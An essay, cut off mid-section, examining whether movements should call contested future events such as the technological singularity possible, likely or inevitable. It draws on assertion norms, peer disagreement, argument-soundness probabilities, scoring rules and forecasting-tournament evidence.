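# Possible or inevitable: how the confidence of a contested prediction affects a movement's credibility

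## What is the difference between calling an event possible and calling it inevitable?

Some movements warn of or hope for a large future event, such as an ecological collapse, a revolution, or the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Each of these is, or once was, the subject of a contested prediction, which is a claim about the future that informed people disagree about and nobody can yet check. A movement has to decide whether to call its event possible, likely or inevitable. These claims require different amounts of evidence and can be wrong in different ways, and the choice may affect whether outsiders believe anything else the movement says.

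Much of the quarrel over the word "inevitable" has concerned the technological singularity, the supposed moment when technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and the old ways of forecasting stop working. In 2010 Ari Schulman started a series called the Transhumanist Inevitability Watch on Futurisms, a blog of The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to take the human body and mind far beyond their present limits. They used the name "argument from incredulity" for the claim that a prediction must be false because it sounds too fantastic. Schulman agreed that this was a bad argument, but he thought transhumanists had a bad argument of their own, the "argument from inevitability", which tended to have just as little evidence behind it and was at least as morally suspect.

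Schulman's first example came from the transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov, who had announced that transhumanism "has already won". Anissimov's evidence was that Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* had made the bestseller lists and that *Avatar*, a film about a man who takes on a new body through a brain-computer interface, had become the highest-grossing film ever. Schulman replied that by that standard pirates and wizards had won too. The objection is fair, but this is not a clear example of calling a future event inevitable, because Anissimov was claiming victory for an attitude. When he discussed the future, he added the condition that humanity must first survive its "embryonic stage" and keep control of its own destiny. Elsewhere he argued that preventing risks to humanity's existence should come before life extension, which suggests he did not consider a good outcome certain.

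The quarrel resumed, apparently early in 2011, after malware got into Anissimov's server and a Futurisms writer made fun of him in *Transhumanist Tech Failures*, at The New Atlantis. Anissimov joked that the journal would next cite the malware as evidence that a singularity will never happen. The writer replied there that the Futurisms bloggers disagreed about whether it would happen. One found many of the broad predictions of transhumanism basically implausible, while two others, including the writer, thought a good many of them at least theoretically possible. All of them denied that the singularity was inevitable, but a person can deny that whether they give it a 1% chance or a 90% chance.

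Both posts relied on a remark by Joseph Weizenbaum, a pioneer of artificial intelligence (AI) who became one of its critics. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he called the myth of technological, political and social inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it takes responsibility away from everyone who believes it. His criticism concerns the belief's effect on people who hold it, so it would apply even if the predicted machines arrived on time.

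### Credence and credibility

Singularity Weblog's *NOT Logic, BIOLogic* makes the same separation explicitly, arguing that inevitability claims relieve believers of choice and builders of responsibility whether or not the claims come true. So an argument about the word "inevitable" can be about the evidence, the effects of saying it, or what an honest speaker ought to say, and people switch between these without noticing. Schulman did so in a single post, attacking Anissimov's evidence and then quoting Weizenbaum on conscience, though neither point supports the other. How a claim affects trust is also a factual question about audiences. A speaker with excellent grounds for 95% confidence might lose an audience's trust by stating that figure, while another with no grounds at all might gain it. Knowing which happens more often would not settle what a speaker should say, because a claim can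 win trust and still be false.

A person's *credence* is their degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (sure it is false) to 1 (sure it is true). *Expressed confidence* is how sure the person sounds or says they are, which can be much higher or lower than their credence. *Calibration* is how well confidence matches accuracy over many claims. For example, about 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster holds at 70% come true. Calibration cannot be judged from a single forecast, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions should fail about three times in ten.

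*Reliability* is how accurate a source's statements are. *Credibility* is how reliable an audience thinks the source is. The two can easily differ, because audiences have to judge from clues, and the clues can conflict. A comment signed by Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, describes such a conflict. It appears under Aaronson's December 2023 essay *On being wrong about AI*. Norvig wrote that some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed wildly optimistic to him and rested on little more than the idea that some things follow an exponential curve, so this one will too. This method lowered Kurzweil's credibility with him, but Kurzweil's record raised it, because many of his past predictions had proved accurate and had certainly done better than Norvig's own. Norvig had not been able to resolve the conflict, though over time he leaned more towards Kurzweil.

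### What "possible" commits a speaker to

An event is *logically* possible if describing it involves no contradiction. It is *physically* possible if it also breaks no law of nature, so a perpetual motion machine is logically but not physically possible. It is *epistemically* possible if nothing the speaker knows rules it out.

Epistemic possibility depends on what the speaker knows. For example, the P versus NP problem in theoretical computer science is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most specialists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. One of the two answers is logically impossible, yet both are epistemically possible for everyone alive. The less a person knows, the more things are possible in this sense. Someone who says "it's possible" may therefore be reporting a discovery about the world or just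 a gap in their own knowledge, and the wording is the same in both cases.

Predictions about technology usually start from physical possibility. Ramez Naam, a novelist who has also written a book in favour of biological enhancement, said in Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity* that he believed "100%" that smarter-than-human machine intelligence was possible in principle. He also thought it was far harder and further away than its most enthusiastic proponents believed. These views are consistent, because someone can be certain that an event is possible and still think it unlikely to happen soon.

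The computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out this position at more length in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post of the late 2000s. He wrote that uploading minds and building superintelligent machines were compatible with all known laws of physics, and might even happen if humans survived long enough. He agreed with Kurzweil that death and disease are bad and that overcoming nature through technology is fine. But he denied that any of it was near, by which he meant before 2045, or even 2300. He argued that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to answer before building human-level AI. He also argued that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover an unforeseen reason why it was the wrong goal, so the absence of a known objection counts for less. If forced to guess, he said, he would expect a slog of many centuries or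 millennia.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was difficult and distant. Yudkowsky wrote that heavier-than-air flight still looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off.

By 2023 Aaronson had largely conceded. He had thought of himself as radically uncertain, with his uncertainty "in the exponent", meaning that he could not say even to the nearest power of ten how many years dramatic change would take. But he had put the burden of proof only on people who said it was coming. If someone cannot tell tens of years from hundreds or thousands, and spreads their credence evenly over those three ranges, a third of it falls within the first century, which is too much to justify calling the change "far" off. In his defence, Aaronson pointed out that Yudkowsky and nearly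 everyone else had failed to foresee what large neural networks would do, and that the few who did foresee it, notably Kurzweil, had given dates too precise for him to believe that a sound method lay behind them. That defence is reasonable, but moving from "possible" to "possible but unlikely" is still a claim, and it needs evidence just as much as moving to "possible and likely" does.

### Two meanings of "inevitable"

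"Inevitable" can mean that an event is certain, with a probability at or near 1, or that it is unavoidable, meaning no one can prevent it. People will certainly set off fireworks next New Year's Eve, for example, even though they could choose not to. But if astronomers gave a newly found asteroid a 10% chance of being on course to hit the Earth, with no time left to deflect it, a collision would be far from certain, though no one could prevent it if the asteroid were on course.

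Weizenbaum's remark applies to the second meaning. Someone who is certain that a company will build a machine because its directors have decided to has no reason to excuse the directors. They have an excuse only when they say that the machine would have been built without them.

Kurzweil is the usual example of the first meaning. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, describes him as taking an exponential "law of accelerating returns" as proof that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable", with machines able to do everything a human can by 2029 and the singularity itself by 2045. His argument therefore depends on the trend continuing. Science 2.0's *Singularity* accepts that AI is possible but rejects this inference because it extrapolates ill-defined measures very far while ignoring how the rest of the world changes along with them. As Aaronson notes, Kurzweil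 knows that exponential curves eventually flatten, but he expects this one to continue until it meets fundamental physical limits. That may be a good forecast, but it does not prove that the singularity is inevitable.

This also irritated some people inside the movement. The Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010) reports that Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil from the audience whether the singularity was good or bad and what people could do about it, and that Kurzweil had no answer. There is little to say about what people could do if the outcome is fixed.

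The classic statement of the second meaning comes from a talk by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the term "singularity." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote, "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." His reason was competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. Progress would continue even if governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it.

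Readers tend to overlook the "if" in that sentence. Vinge thought that the singularity might not happen at all. He mentioned philosophical arguments against machine minds, and the conjecture that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. He was quite sure that nobody could stop the event if it was possible, but less sure that it was possible. The probability that it will happen is the product of these two credences, so it cannot exceed the smaller one. Somebody who is 70% confident that a singularity can happen, and completely confident that if it can it will, is 70% confident that it will. Calling the event unavoidable only rules out the hope that people might prevent it.

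The competition argument shows that there is pressure to develop a technology, but historical examples are mixed on whether that pressure makes development inevitable. A reader of Schulman's post offered nuclear weapons as the stock example of something close to totally inevitable, given rival states and a certain series of scientific discoveries. Schulman answered with cloning, embryonic stem cell research and steroids, where he thought public argument had changed the path a good deal. Charles Rubin, a political scientist who also wrote for Futurisms, had earlier identified the argument that if "we" do not develop an enhancement somebody else will. In *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, Rubin (2006) remarked that the twentieth century was full of "historical inevitabilities that weren't". That is a good reason to distrust claims of inevitability, but it cannot show that any particular claim is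 false.

Schulman's post ended by calling humanity's future "always a matter of human choice", but in the same exchange with his reader he agreed that many technological and social changes are inevitable, though the specific form they take is not. Vinge thought nearly the same. He argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, but added that people initiate it and have some freedom to set the initial conditions, as someone might with an avalanche. He was therefore not a fatalist in the sense of thinking that effort makes no difference. Much of the disagreement between the two men comes from how broadly each describes the event. On anyone's view, some large technological change is close to unavoidable, but a particular technology, in a particular form and under particular owners, hardly ever is.

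In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) describes the belief that artificial superintelligence is inevitable as widespread, argues that it is false, and blames it for a lot of bad discourse.

### What a date or a condition changes

Vinge was also more careful about timing than most. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but noted the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like that for the last thirty. Because a prediction of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely, Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so anyone can check his prediction once 2030 is over.

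Adding a date to a prediction can lower its probability but never raise it. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2045, so nobody can coherently be more confident that an event will happen by the earlier date than by the later one, or by any date than that it will ever happen. Someone who predicts an event "by 2045" runs a greater risk of being wrong than someone who predicts it "someday", but also tells the listener more.

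A person can be confident in a conditional prediction and still think the outcome is unlikely. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superhuman AI. The title doesn't give the probability that everyone will die, which also depends on the chance that somebody builds it. Suppose one person is 95% confident in the conditional and thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone builds superhuman AI this century. Their credence in death by this route this century is 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. A second person who is equally confident in the conditional, but thinks the chance of building is 90%, arrives at about 86%. Even certainty about the conditional wouldn't make the deaths inevitable, because people may be able to prevent superhuman AI from being built, which is the point of the book.

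Calling an event possible, with no date or condition, is the safest claim, but safer claims have less content, as the philosopher Karl Popper explained in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). A listener learns more from "it will rain on Friday" and "it will be fine on Saturday" together than from either alone, but the chance that both are true is no greater than the chance of either, and usually smaller. One of Popper's measures sets the content of a statement *a* at 1 − *p*(*a*), so a statement that is bound to be true has zero content. Popper meant logical probability rather than degrees of belief, but the trade-off holds for degrees of belief as well.

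So a movement that retreats to "we only say it's possible" has made itself very hard to refute, and has also stopped telling people much. No quantity of uneventful years counts against a possibility. Nor, strictly, does it count against "it will happen eventually", since there is always another year. The exception is an audience that thinks the thing cannot happen. To someone persuaded by the arguments against machine minds that Vinge mentioned, "it is possible" is real news, and the speaker has to earn it. (What listeners actually take "possible" or "likely" to mean is another matter, and they vary.)

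### Must it happen sometime?

People often go from calling an event possible to calling it inevitable by reasoning that anything that can happen must happen given enough time. Whether this is right depends on the chance that the event occurs in each year, given that it has not already occurred.

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening every year. The probability of getting through *n* years without it is 0.99ⁿ, so the probability that it has happened by then is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 63% after a century and approaches 1 as the years go on, so under this assumption it is safe to say that the event will happen eventually.

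In another case, the yearly chance starts higher, at 2%, and each year after that it is 97% of what it was the year before.

| Years elapsed | Chance constant at 1% | Chance starts at 2%, shrinks by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 16% |
| 50 | 39% | 41% |
| 100 | 63% | 47% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% |
| No limit | tends to 100% | never passes about 49% |

For the first fifty years, the second event is more likely than the first to have happened. After that, the probability that it has happened barely rises. Although the event remains possible every year, forever, it is slightly more likely never to happen than to happen.

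The probability that the event eventually happens tends to 1 if the yearly chances, added together, grow without limit, and stays below 1 if they don't. In the second column, the sum of 2%, 1.94%, 1.88% and so on never gets beyond about 67%. But yearly chances can also shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit, as when the chance is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The probability that the event has happened is then 50% after a century and 91% after a thousand years, and it tends to 1.

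"It must happen sometime" therefore assumes that the yearly chance does not fall too fast. That is a sensible assumption for large earthquakes on an active fault, but much less obvious for a technology. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future, but he also described how the chance of it could fade. In his "Age of Failed Dreams", large software projects keep failing, demand for better hardware drops because nobody can use it, manufacturers slow down, and the basic research behind them stagnates. Each failure makes the next attempt less likely. He also considered catastrophes, and the yearly chance would fall to zero if a civilisation destroyed itself.

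Doubt about whether an event is possible also limits how confident someone can be that it will eventually happen. Suppose someone is 80% confident that an event is possible, and thinks that if it is possible, it has a steady 1% chance of happening each year. The probability they assign to the event happening rises toward 80% as the time period gets longer, but never exceeds it. If a hundred years pass without the event, Bayes' rule implies that their confidence that it is possible should fall to about 59%.

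## How confident may a speaker be in a contested long-range prediction?

The credences in those examples were given. In a real dispute, a speaker has to work out a credence from the evidence and then decide what that credence justifies saying. These are separate problems, because someone can hold a sensible credence of 0.8 in an event and still be wrong to announce that it will happen.

### What it takes to say "it will happen"

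Many philosophers think that people may assert only what they know. Timothy Williamson (1996) gave the best-known defence of this *knowledge norm*, and compared it to the rules of chess, which define the game as well as restricting the players. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects the evidence for it, mostly from ordinary conversation. If someone says "the shop is shut", a listener can fairly ask "How do you know?", although the speaker never mentioned knowledge. A speaker with no answer usually retreats to "I think it's shut". Saying "it's shut, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, even though it could be true.

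Lottery examples suggest that a speaker needs more than a high probability to say flatly that something will happen. *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* gives the example of someone holding one of 20 million tickets in a lottery with one winner. The chance that the ticket will lose is 0.99999995. It still seems wrong for the holder to say "It's a loser" before the draw, though "It's all but certain that it's a loser" is fine. The knowledge norm explains this, since the holder doesn't know that the ticket will lose. If that is right, a movement whose model gives 95% can't justify saying "it will happen" by improving the model until it gives 99%.

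Predictions seem to be a problem for the norm that speakers should assert only what they know, because people often make them without knowing that they will come true, and hardly anyone objects. Benton (2012), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, discusses an example by Matthew Weiner. Captain Jack Aubrey, who has fought the French navy for years, watches its ships manoeuvre and tells his lieutenant, "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." He doesn't know this, but he seems to be doing nothing wrong. Benton replies that the lieutenant can still ask how he knows, and that Aubrey would then fall back on "my prediction is that they will", which makes sense only if his original statement claimed more. Benton thinks listeners overlook the breach of the norm because a battle forces a commander to speak before anyone can know.

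Members of a movement may feel the same urgency about their own prediction. That urgency is a reason to act before the facts are known, but it seldom prevents a speaker from calling the prediction probable rather than certain.

Benton and John Turri later proposed a separate rule for predictions in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations* (2014). Under this rule, a speaker may predict an event if and only if they properly expect it, meaning that their evidence makes it more likely than not and their credence follows the evidence. On their scale of commitment, a guess needs no evidence and earns no credit if it comes true. A prediction needs a proper expectation and earns a little credit, an assertion needs knowledge and earns full credit, and a guarantee requires speakers to know that they know.

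"I predict a singularity this century" requires a well-founded credence above 0.5. This rule is not very demanding, but it still has hard cases. Before a basketball tournament with 64 teams, people "predict" a winner whom they give much less than an even chance, and Benton and Turri are unsure whether that is really a guess. They also admit that combining predictions raises a difficulty. Each number on a fair die has a five in six chance of not coming up, so a speaker may predict of each number that it won't come up, although one of them must. Movements face a milder version of this problem. Someone who makes ten independent predictions, each with a credence of 0.8, may properly make each one, but the chance that all ten come true is only about 11%.

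Other philosophers think the requirements for assertion are lower. Smith (2022), in *Two accounts of assertion*, argues that a norm of justified belief explains the evidence from lotteries and conversation at least as well as a norm of knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst (2021), in *Assertion is weak*, go further, arguing that people may say what they believe, and that belief can rest on weak evidence if the claim is informative enough. This resembles the trade-off Popper described between safety and content. On Mandelkern and Dorst's view, a speaker who is 60% confident that machines will overtake people this century might be entitled to say that they will.

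It is an open question whether a credence of 0.6 or 0.8 can justify the word "will". The weaker norms give much less support for saying "inevitable" in the sense of certain, since somebody whose credence is 0.6 doesn't believe the outcome is certain.

### Asserting the probability instead

A speaker who can't properly say that an event will happen can say how likely it is. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives a theory of such statements in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). Philosophers usually take what a person believes or asserts to be a proposition, which is true in some possible worlds and false in others. Moss takes it to be a *probabilistic content*, which is a set of probability spaces, each consisting of some possible worlds and a probability distribution over them. The content of "it will probably rain" is the set of all spaces in which rain has a probability above one half, and a person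 believes it if their credences match one of those spaces.

Moss's more controversial thesis is that credences can be knowledge, so a person with a credence of 0.4 in rain may thereby know something. If so, someone who is in no position to know that an event will happen may still know that it is 70% likely, and can say so without breaking even the knowledge norm. This helps people who make contested predictions, but only if their credence qualifies as knowledge. A figure the speaker chose because it felt about right presumably does not qualify.

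Kenny Easwaran (2018), in a review also titled *Probabilistic Knowledge*, says the biggest worry is about truth. People can know only what is true, but a restaurant is either to the left or to the right, so it is hard to see what could make "it is *probably* to the left" true. Moss answers with a kind of expressivism, on which calling such a claim true is roughly a way of agreeing with it, not of reporting an objective chance. The same problem comes up when critics call a 70% forecast wrong because the event never happened.

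Moss's theory also applies to plain statements. Taken strictly, it implies that Easwaran believes Paris is the largest city in Europe only if his credences leave no possibility that London is larger. Moss therefore treats most talk of belief and knowledge as loose speech, like saying that a meeting starts at three o'clock when it starts at about three. Listeners allow some imprecision, and words such as "exactly" or "for sure" rule it out. "Inevitable" seems to do the same to a prediction. A charitable listener can take "machines will outthink us by 2045" as close enough to "very probably", but a speaker who adds that this is inevitable is asking to be taken strictly.

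Van Elswyk explains in *Hedged testimony* that a hedge reduces the speaker's responsibility and changes which attitude the hearer has a warrant to form. Someone who says "probably" has less to answer for if the predicted event doesn't happen, but gives the audience a warrant only for less than full belief.

### When informed people disagree

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen recalled that some intelligent people had told him with utter certainty that the singularity was "complete tosh", while others, equally intelligent and certain, had told him that it should be one of humanity's central concerns. At least one of these groups was far too confident, and neither could tell from how certain it felt whether it was overconfident.

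Epistemologists have studied a simplified version of this problem, in which two people are *peers*, meaning that they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Neither has any special reason to trust their own arithmetic, so both should become less confident. On *conciliatory* views, the same applies to disagreement in general. In Adam Elga's version, a peer's opinion gets as much weight as one's own. The simplest way to apply this is to average the two credences, so peers at 0.9 and 0.3 both move to 0.6. By Benton and Turri's rule, the one who started at 0.9 may still predict the event, but only narrowly. If the sceptic had started at 0.05, the average would be below 0.5, and neither could properly predict it.

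Philosophers who hold *steadfast* views deny that disagreement must have this effect. Thomas Kelly, in an early defence, argued that a peer who has judged the evidence correctly may keep their credence, because the evidence still supports what it did before. Kelly may be right about what the evidence supports, but his argument is little use as advice, since both parties believe they judged correctly.

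In real disputes, people rarely accept that their opponents are peers. Elga pointed out that those who disagree about one large question usually disagree about many connected ones, which gives each side a reason to think the other a poor judge. That conclusion is sometimes fair, for instance when a critic has never looked at the arguments. But where hardly anyone has a long record of checked forecasts, people's reasons for thinking themselves the better judges mostly come from the dispute itself. A speaker in this position doesn't have to give every opponent's view equal weight, but would need unusual grounds for a confidence of 0.99.

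Sanford Goldberg examines assertion under systematic disagreement, which is widespread, long-lasting and covers many connected questions. Philosophy is his main case. He accepts that such disagreement usually prevents knowledge, and often justified belief too. A norm that always required knowledge would therefore forbid philosophers to assert most of their own views. Goldberg avoids this result by letting the norm vary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks knowledge may be the default requirement, but the standard in a given conversation depends partly on what the participants can reasonably take to be common ground, including how good the available information on the topic is likely to be. Everyone in a philosophy seminar understands that nobody there can settle whether people have free will, so a speaker who says "we have free will" isn't claiming to know it.

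If Goldberg is right, the same prediction can be proper in one place and improper in another. At a conference of people who study the far future, saying "there will be a singularity" may count as defending a position, because everyone present knows how contested it is. A newspaper reader may not know that and could reasonably assume the usual standard applies. Movements often develop their claims among insiders and then repeat them in the same words to the public, who lack the shared understanding that excused those words.

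Researchers can also promote a view without believing it. Will Fleisher uses the term *endorsement* for committing to a theory, defending it and building on it, which researchers do partly because inquiry goes better when people develop rival theories. Alexandra Plakias has argued that philosophers may publish arguments for conclusions they do not believe. By this reasoning, someone with a credence of 0.2 in an early singularity could help inquiry by writing the best available case for one. But this depends on other people writing the opposing case and on readers understanding that the writer may not believe the conclusion. The reasoning applies less easily when readers want to know what will probably happen because they are choosing a career or deciding how to vote.

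### How much confidence an argument can give

Suppose a speaker is certain that their argument, if sound, makes the event almost inevitable. They still have to allow for the chance that it isn't sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, stated this as a formula. Let X be the event and A the soundness of the argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

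An argument gives only P(X | A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in reports that put the chance of a catastrophe very low, such as one in a billion. If such a report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. They note that the effect is symmetric, so doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates.

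Suppose an argument gives an event a probability of 0.999. A speaker thinks the argument has a 0.9 chance of being sound, and would give the event a probability of 0.3 without it. Their overall credence should be 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.93. This leaves about a one in fourteen chance that the event will not happen, compared with one in a thousand if the argument is sound. If the speaker claims that the argument proves the event inevitable, 0.999 becomes 1, but the overall credence is still about 0.93.

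The argument can contribute at most P(A), here 0.9, to the total. Anything above that has to come from other reasons for expecting the event. To reach an overall credence of 0.99, this speaker would need to think the event about 91% likely even if the argument failed, which few people who rely on one central argument believe.

P(A) is hard to estimate, so Ord and colleagues break it into parts. The background theory has to be adequate for the purpose, the model has to apply it adequately to the case, and the calculations have to be correct. If a speaker gave the theory and the model a 95% chance each and had no doubts about the arithmetic, P(A) would be about 90%. Ord and colleagues also collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. One statistical estimate was that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top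 journals get. The rate of drug-dose errors in hospitals was about 1–2%, and roughly 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws.

Those figures come from work that other people could check against known answers. An argument about the state of technology in 2045 cannot be checked this way, and its flaws are more likely to be in the theory or the model than in the arithmetic. Kurzweil's forecast could fail even if his arithmetic is perfect, because computing power could be the wrong thing to measure. A 10% chance of a serious flaw therefore seems low for most long-range arguments.

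High confidence may still be possible, because a second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose the speaker has two such arguments, each with a 0.9 chance of being sound, and either, if sound, would justify a credence of 0.999. The chance that both are flawed is 0.01, and the overall credence rises to about 0.992. But independence is hard to achieve. Five arguments for a singularity that all assume steady growth in computing power will fail together if that growth stops, so they justify little more confidence than one would.

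Nielsen approached the singularity in another way, by dividing the claim itself into steps. A is the building of computers with at least human intelligence within a hundred years. B is those computers rapidly and repeatedly improving their own intelligence until they far exceed people. C is the resulting transformation of the world beyond recognition. Since he took each step to require the one before it, he could write

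p(C) = p(A) × p(B | A) × p(C | B)

He then asked what range of values a reasonable person might give each factor.

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A: human-level machines within 100 years | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A: rapid self-improvement | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, given B: the world transformed | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

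Nielsen excluded values such as 0.01 and 0.99 because he thought they implied too much understanding. Giving human-level machines a 1% chance would require a deep insight into how thought works and why computers can't do it, and he didn't believe anyone had such an insight. Giving them a 99% chance would require ruling out unknown bottlenecks and a collapse of civilisation during the century. He concluded that people who laughed at the singularity were reacting to how strange it sounded, since even a determined sceptic should give it one chance in 500. By the same calculation, no reasonable person should put its probability above about 73%, let alone call it inevitable.

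Breaking the claim into steps is a good way to find out where two people disagree, but the upper limit it produces is less reliable than it looks, because it partly depends on how many steps Nielsen chose. If he had used ten steps and capped each at 0.9, the limit would have been about 35%, with no new evidence against the event. Each probability also has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and people who multiply long chains of probabilities tend to forget this and give figures that are too low. A breakdown also leaves out other routes to the same result, such as the improvement of human brains, which Vinge included in his essay.

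Nielsen was also writing in 2011, and progress in AI since then justifies a higher figure for A, possibly one above his upper limit. But even with 0.99 for A and his upper limits for B and C, the combined probability is only 80%. Someone who calls the singularity inevitable also needs to be nearly certain of B and C, and progress in AI is weaker evidence about those.

### What overclaiming costs

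Forecasters use scoring rules to penalise misplaced confidence. The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The *logarithmic score* penalises the forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

Under both rules, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating their real credence. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7. A forecaster who says 1 has a Brier score of 0 when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, which averages 0.30. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, which averages 0.21.

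| Stated probability (true chance 0.7) | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes false certainty only moderately. If the true probability is 0.7, saying 0.9 has the same expected penalty as saying 0.5. The logarithmic penalty grows steeply as a forecaster's confidence in a false prediction approaches 1, and it is infinite at 1, so no number of good forecasts can make up for a single such failure. The logarithmic rule fits the literal meaning of "certain", since someone who gives an outcome zero probability can't revise that by Bayes' rule, whatever they observe. Which rule is closer to how audiences treat a failed prediction is a question about psychology.

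### How well people have forecast

The largest body of evidence on confidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years, on 344 questions such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about fifteen, and gave some an hour's training in probability. They measured confidence as the probability that a volunteer gave to the outcome they thought most likely.

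On average, the volunteers were 65.4% confident and correct 63.3% of the time, which is very good calibration. Training made it better. Untrained people who worked alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, while trained teams were overconfident by only 0.7. The volunteers' rating of their own expertise was only weakly related to their accuracy.

The exceptions were the most confident forecasts. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. Volunteers claimed to be absolutely certain in 7.8% of all forecasts, and those came true only 84% of the time. Extreme forecasts were least accurate when people made them early in the life of a question, with most of the relevant events still to come, as is usually the case for long-range predictions.

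These volunteers also had advantages that people who predict a singularity or a revolution lack. Their questions had clear answers and stayed open for an average of 114 days. They received regular scores and could revise their forecasts whenever they liked. People do worse without such help. Moore and colleagues contrast their results with Philip Tetlock's earlier survey of political experts, who were persistently overconfident and no more accurate than people forecasting outside their own fields.

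There is much less evidence on forecasts that span decades. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published a study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose two things that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and the borders of states, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders, where accuracy also declined faster. Long-range forecasting therefore isn't hopeless, and expertise sometimes helps, but even these forecasts were about kinds of events that had happened many times before.

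Forecasts of AI have underestimated its progress, which sceptics did not expect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity, with subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. In 2025 it checked the forecasts that had come due. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so that July. On this question the two groups had Brier scores, where lower is better, of about 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups had also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI, and the institute found further underestimates in checks that continued into 2026.

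These misses show that an excellent record on elections and wars doesn't make someone well calibrated about a technology that is changing quickly. They don't justify calling rapid progress inevitable. Giving an event a 2.3% chance means being 97.7% confident that it won't happen, so the superforecasters were also too confident, in their case about slow progress. A handful of questions about the same technology is also closer to one test than to several, since a single surprise can settle all of them.

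None of these studies can show how confident anyone should be about an event with no precedent. Forecasters in the IARPA tournament learned to start with how often similar events had happened before, but for a singularity that depends on which events count as similar. Someone who compares it to the industrial revolution will start with a very different probability than someone who compares it to failed prophecies of the end of the world.

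Even 20 forecasts are too few to measure calibration well. Someone who makes 20 independent predictions at 95% confidence, but has only an 85% chance of being right on each, still has about an 18% chance of getting at least 19 right and appearing well calibrated. A movement with one major prediction will never have a sample of 20, and if that prediction is human extinction, nobody will be alive to record that it came true.

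Forecasters can test themselves on near-term questions that bear on the distant one. In its 2025 check, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and how likely they thought a long-run catastrophe was, so the results gave no reason to prefer the worried forecasters to the calm ones.

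## Does a recommendation depend on the event being certain?

Movements usually make predictions to get people to act, and people often have good reason to prepare for events they think unlikely. Homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. So a movement that can't justify saying "it will happen" may still be able to justify its recommendations.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and cuts the probability of a loss L by a fraction r. Let p be the probability of the loss if nobody takes the precaution. The expected loss is then pL without the precaution and (1 − r)pL with it, so the precaution avoids an expected loss of prL. It is worth taking when that exceeds its cost:

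prL > C, which means p > C / (rL)

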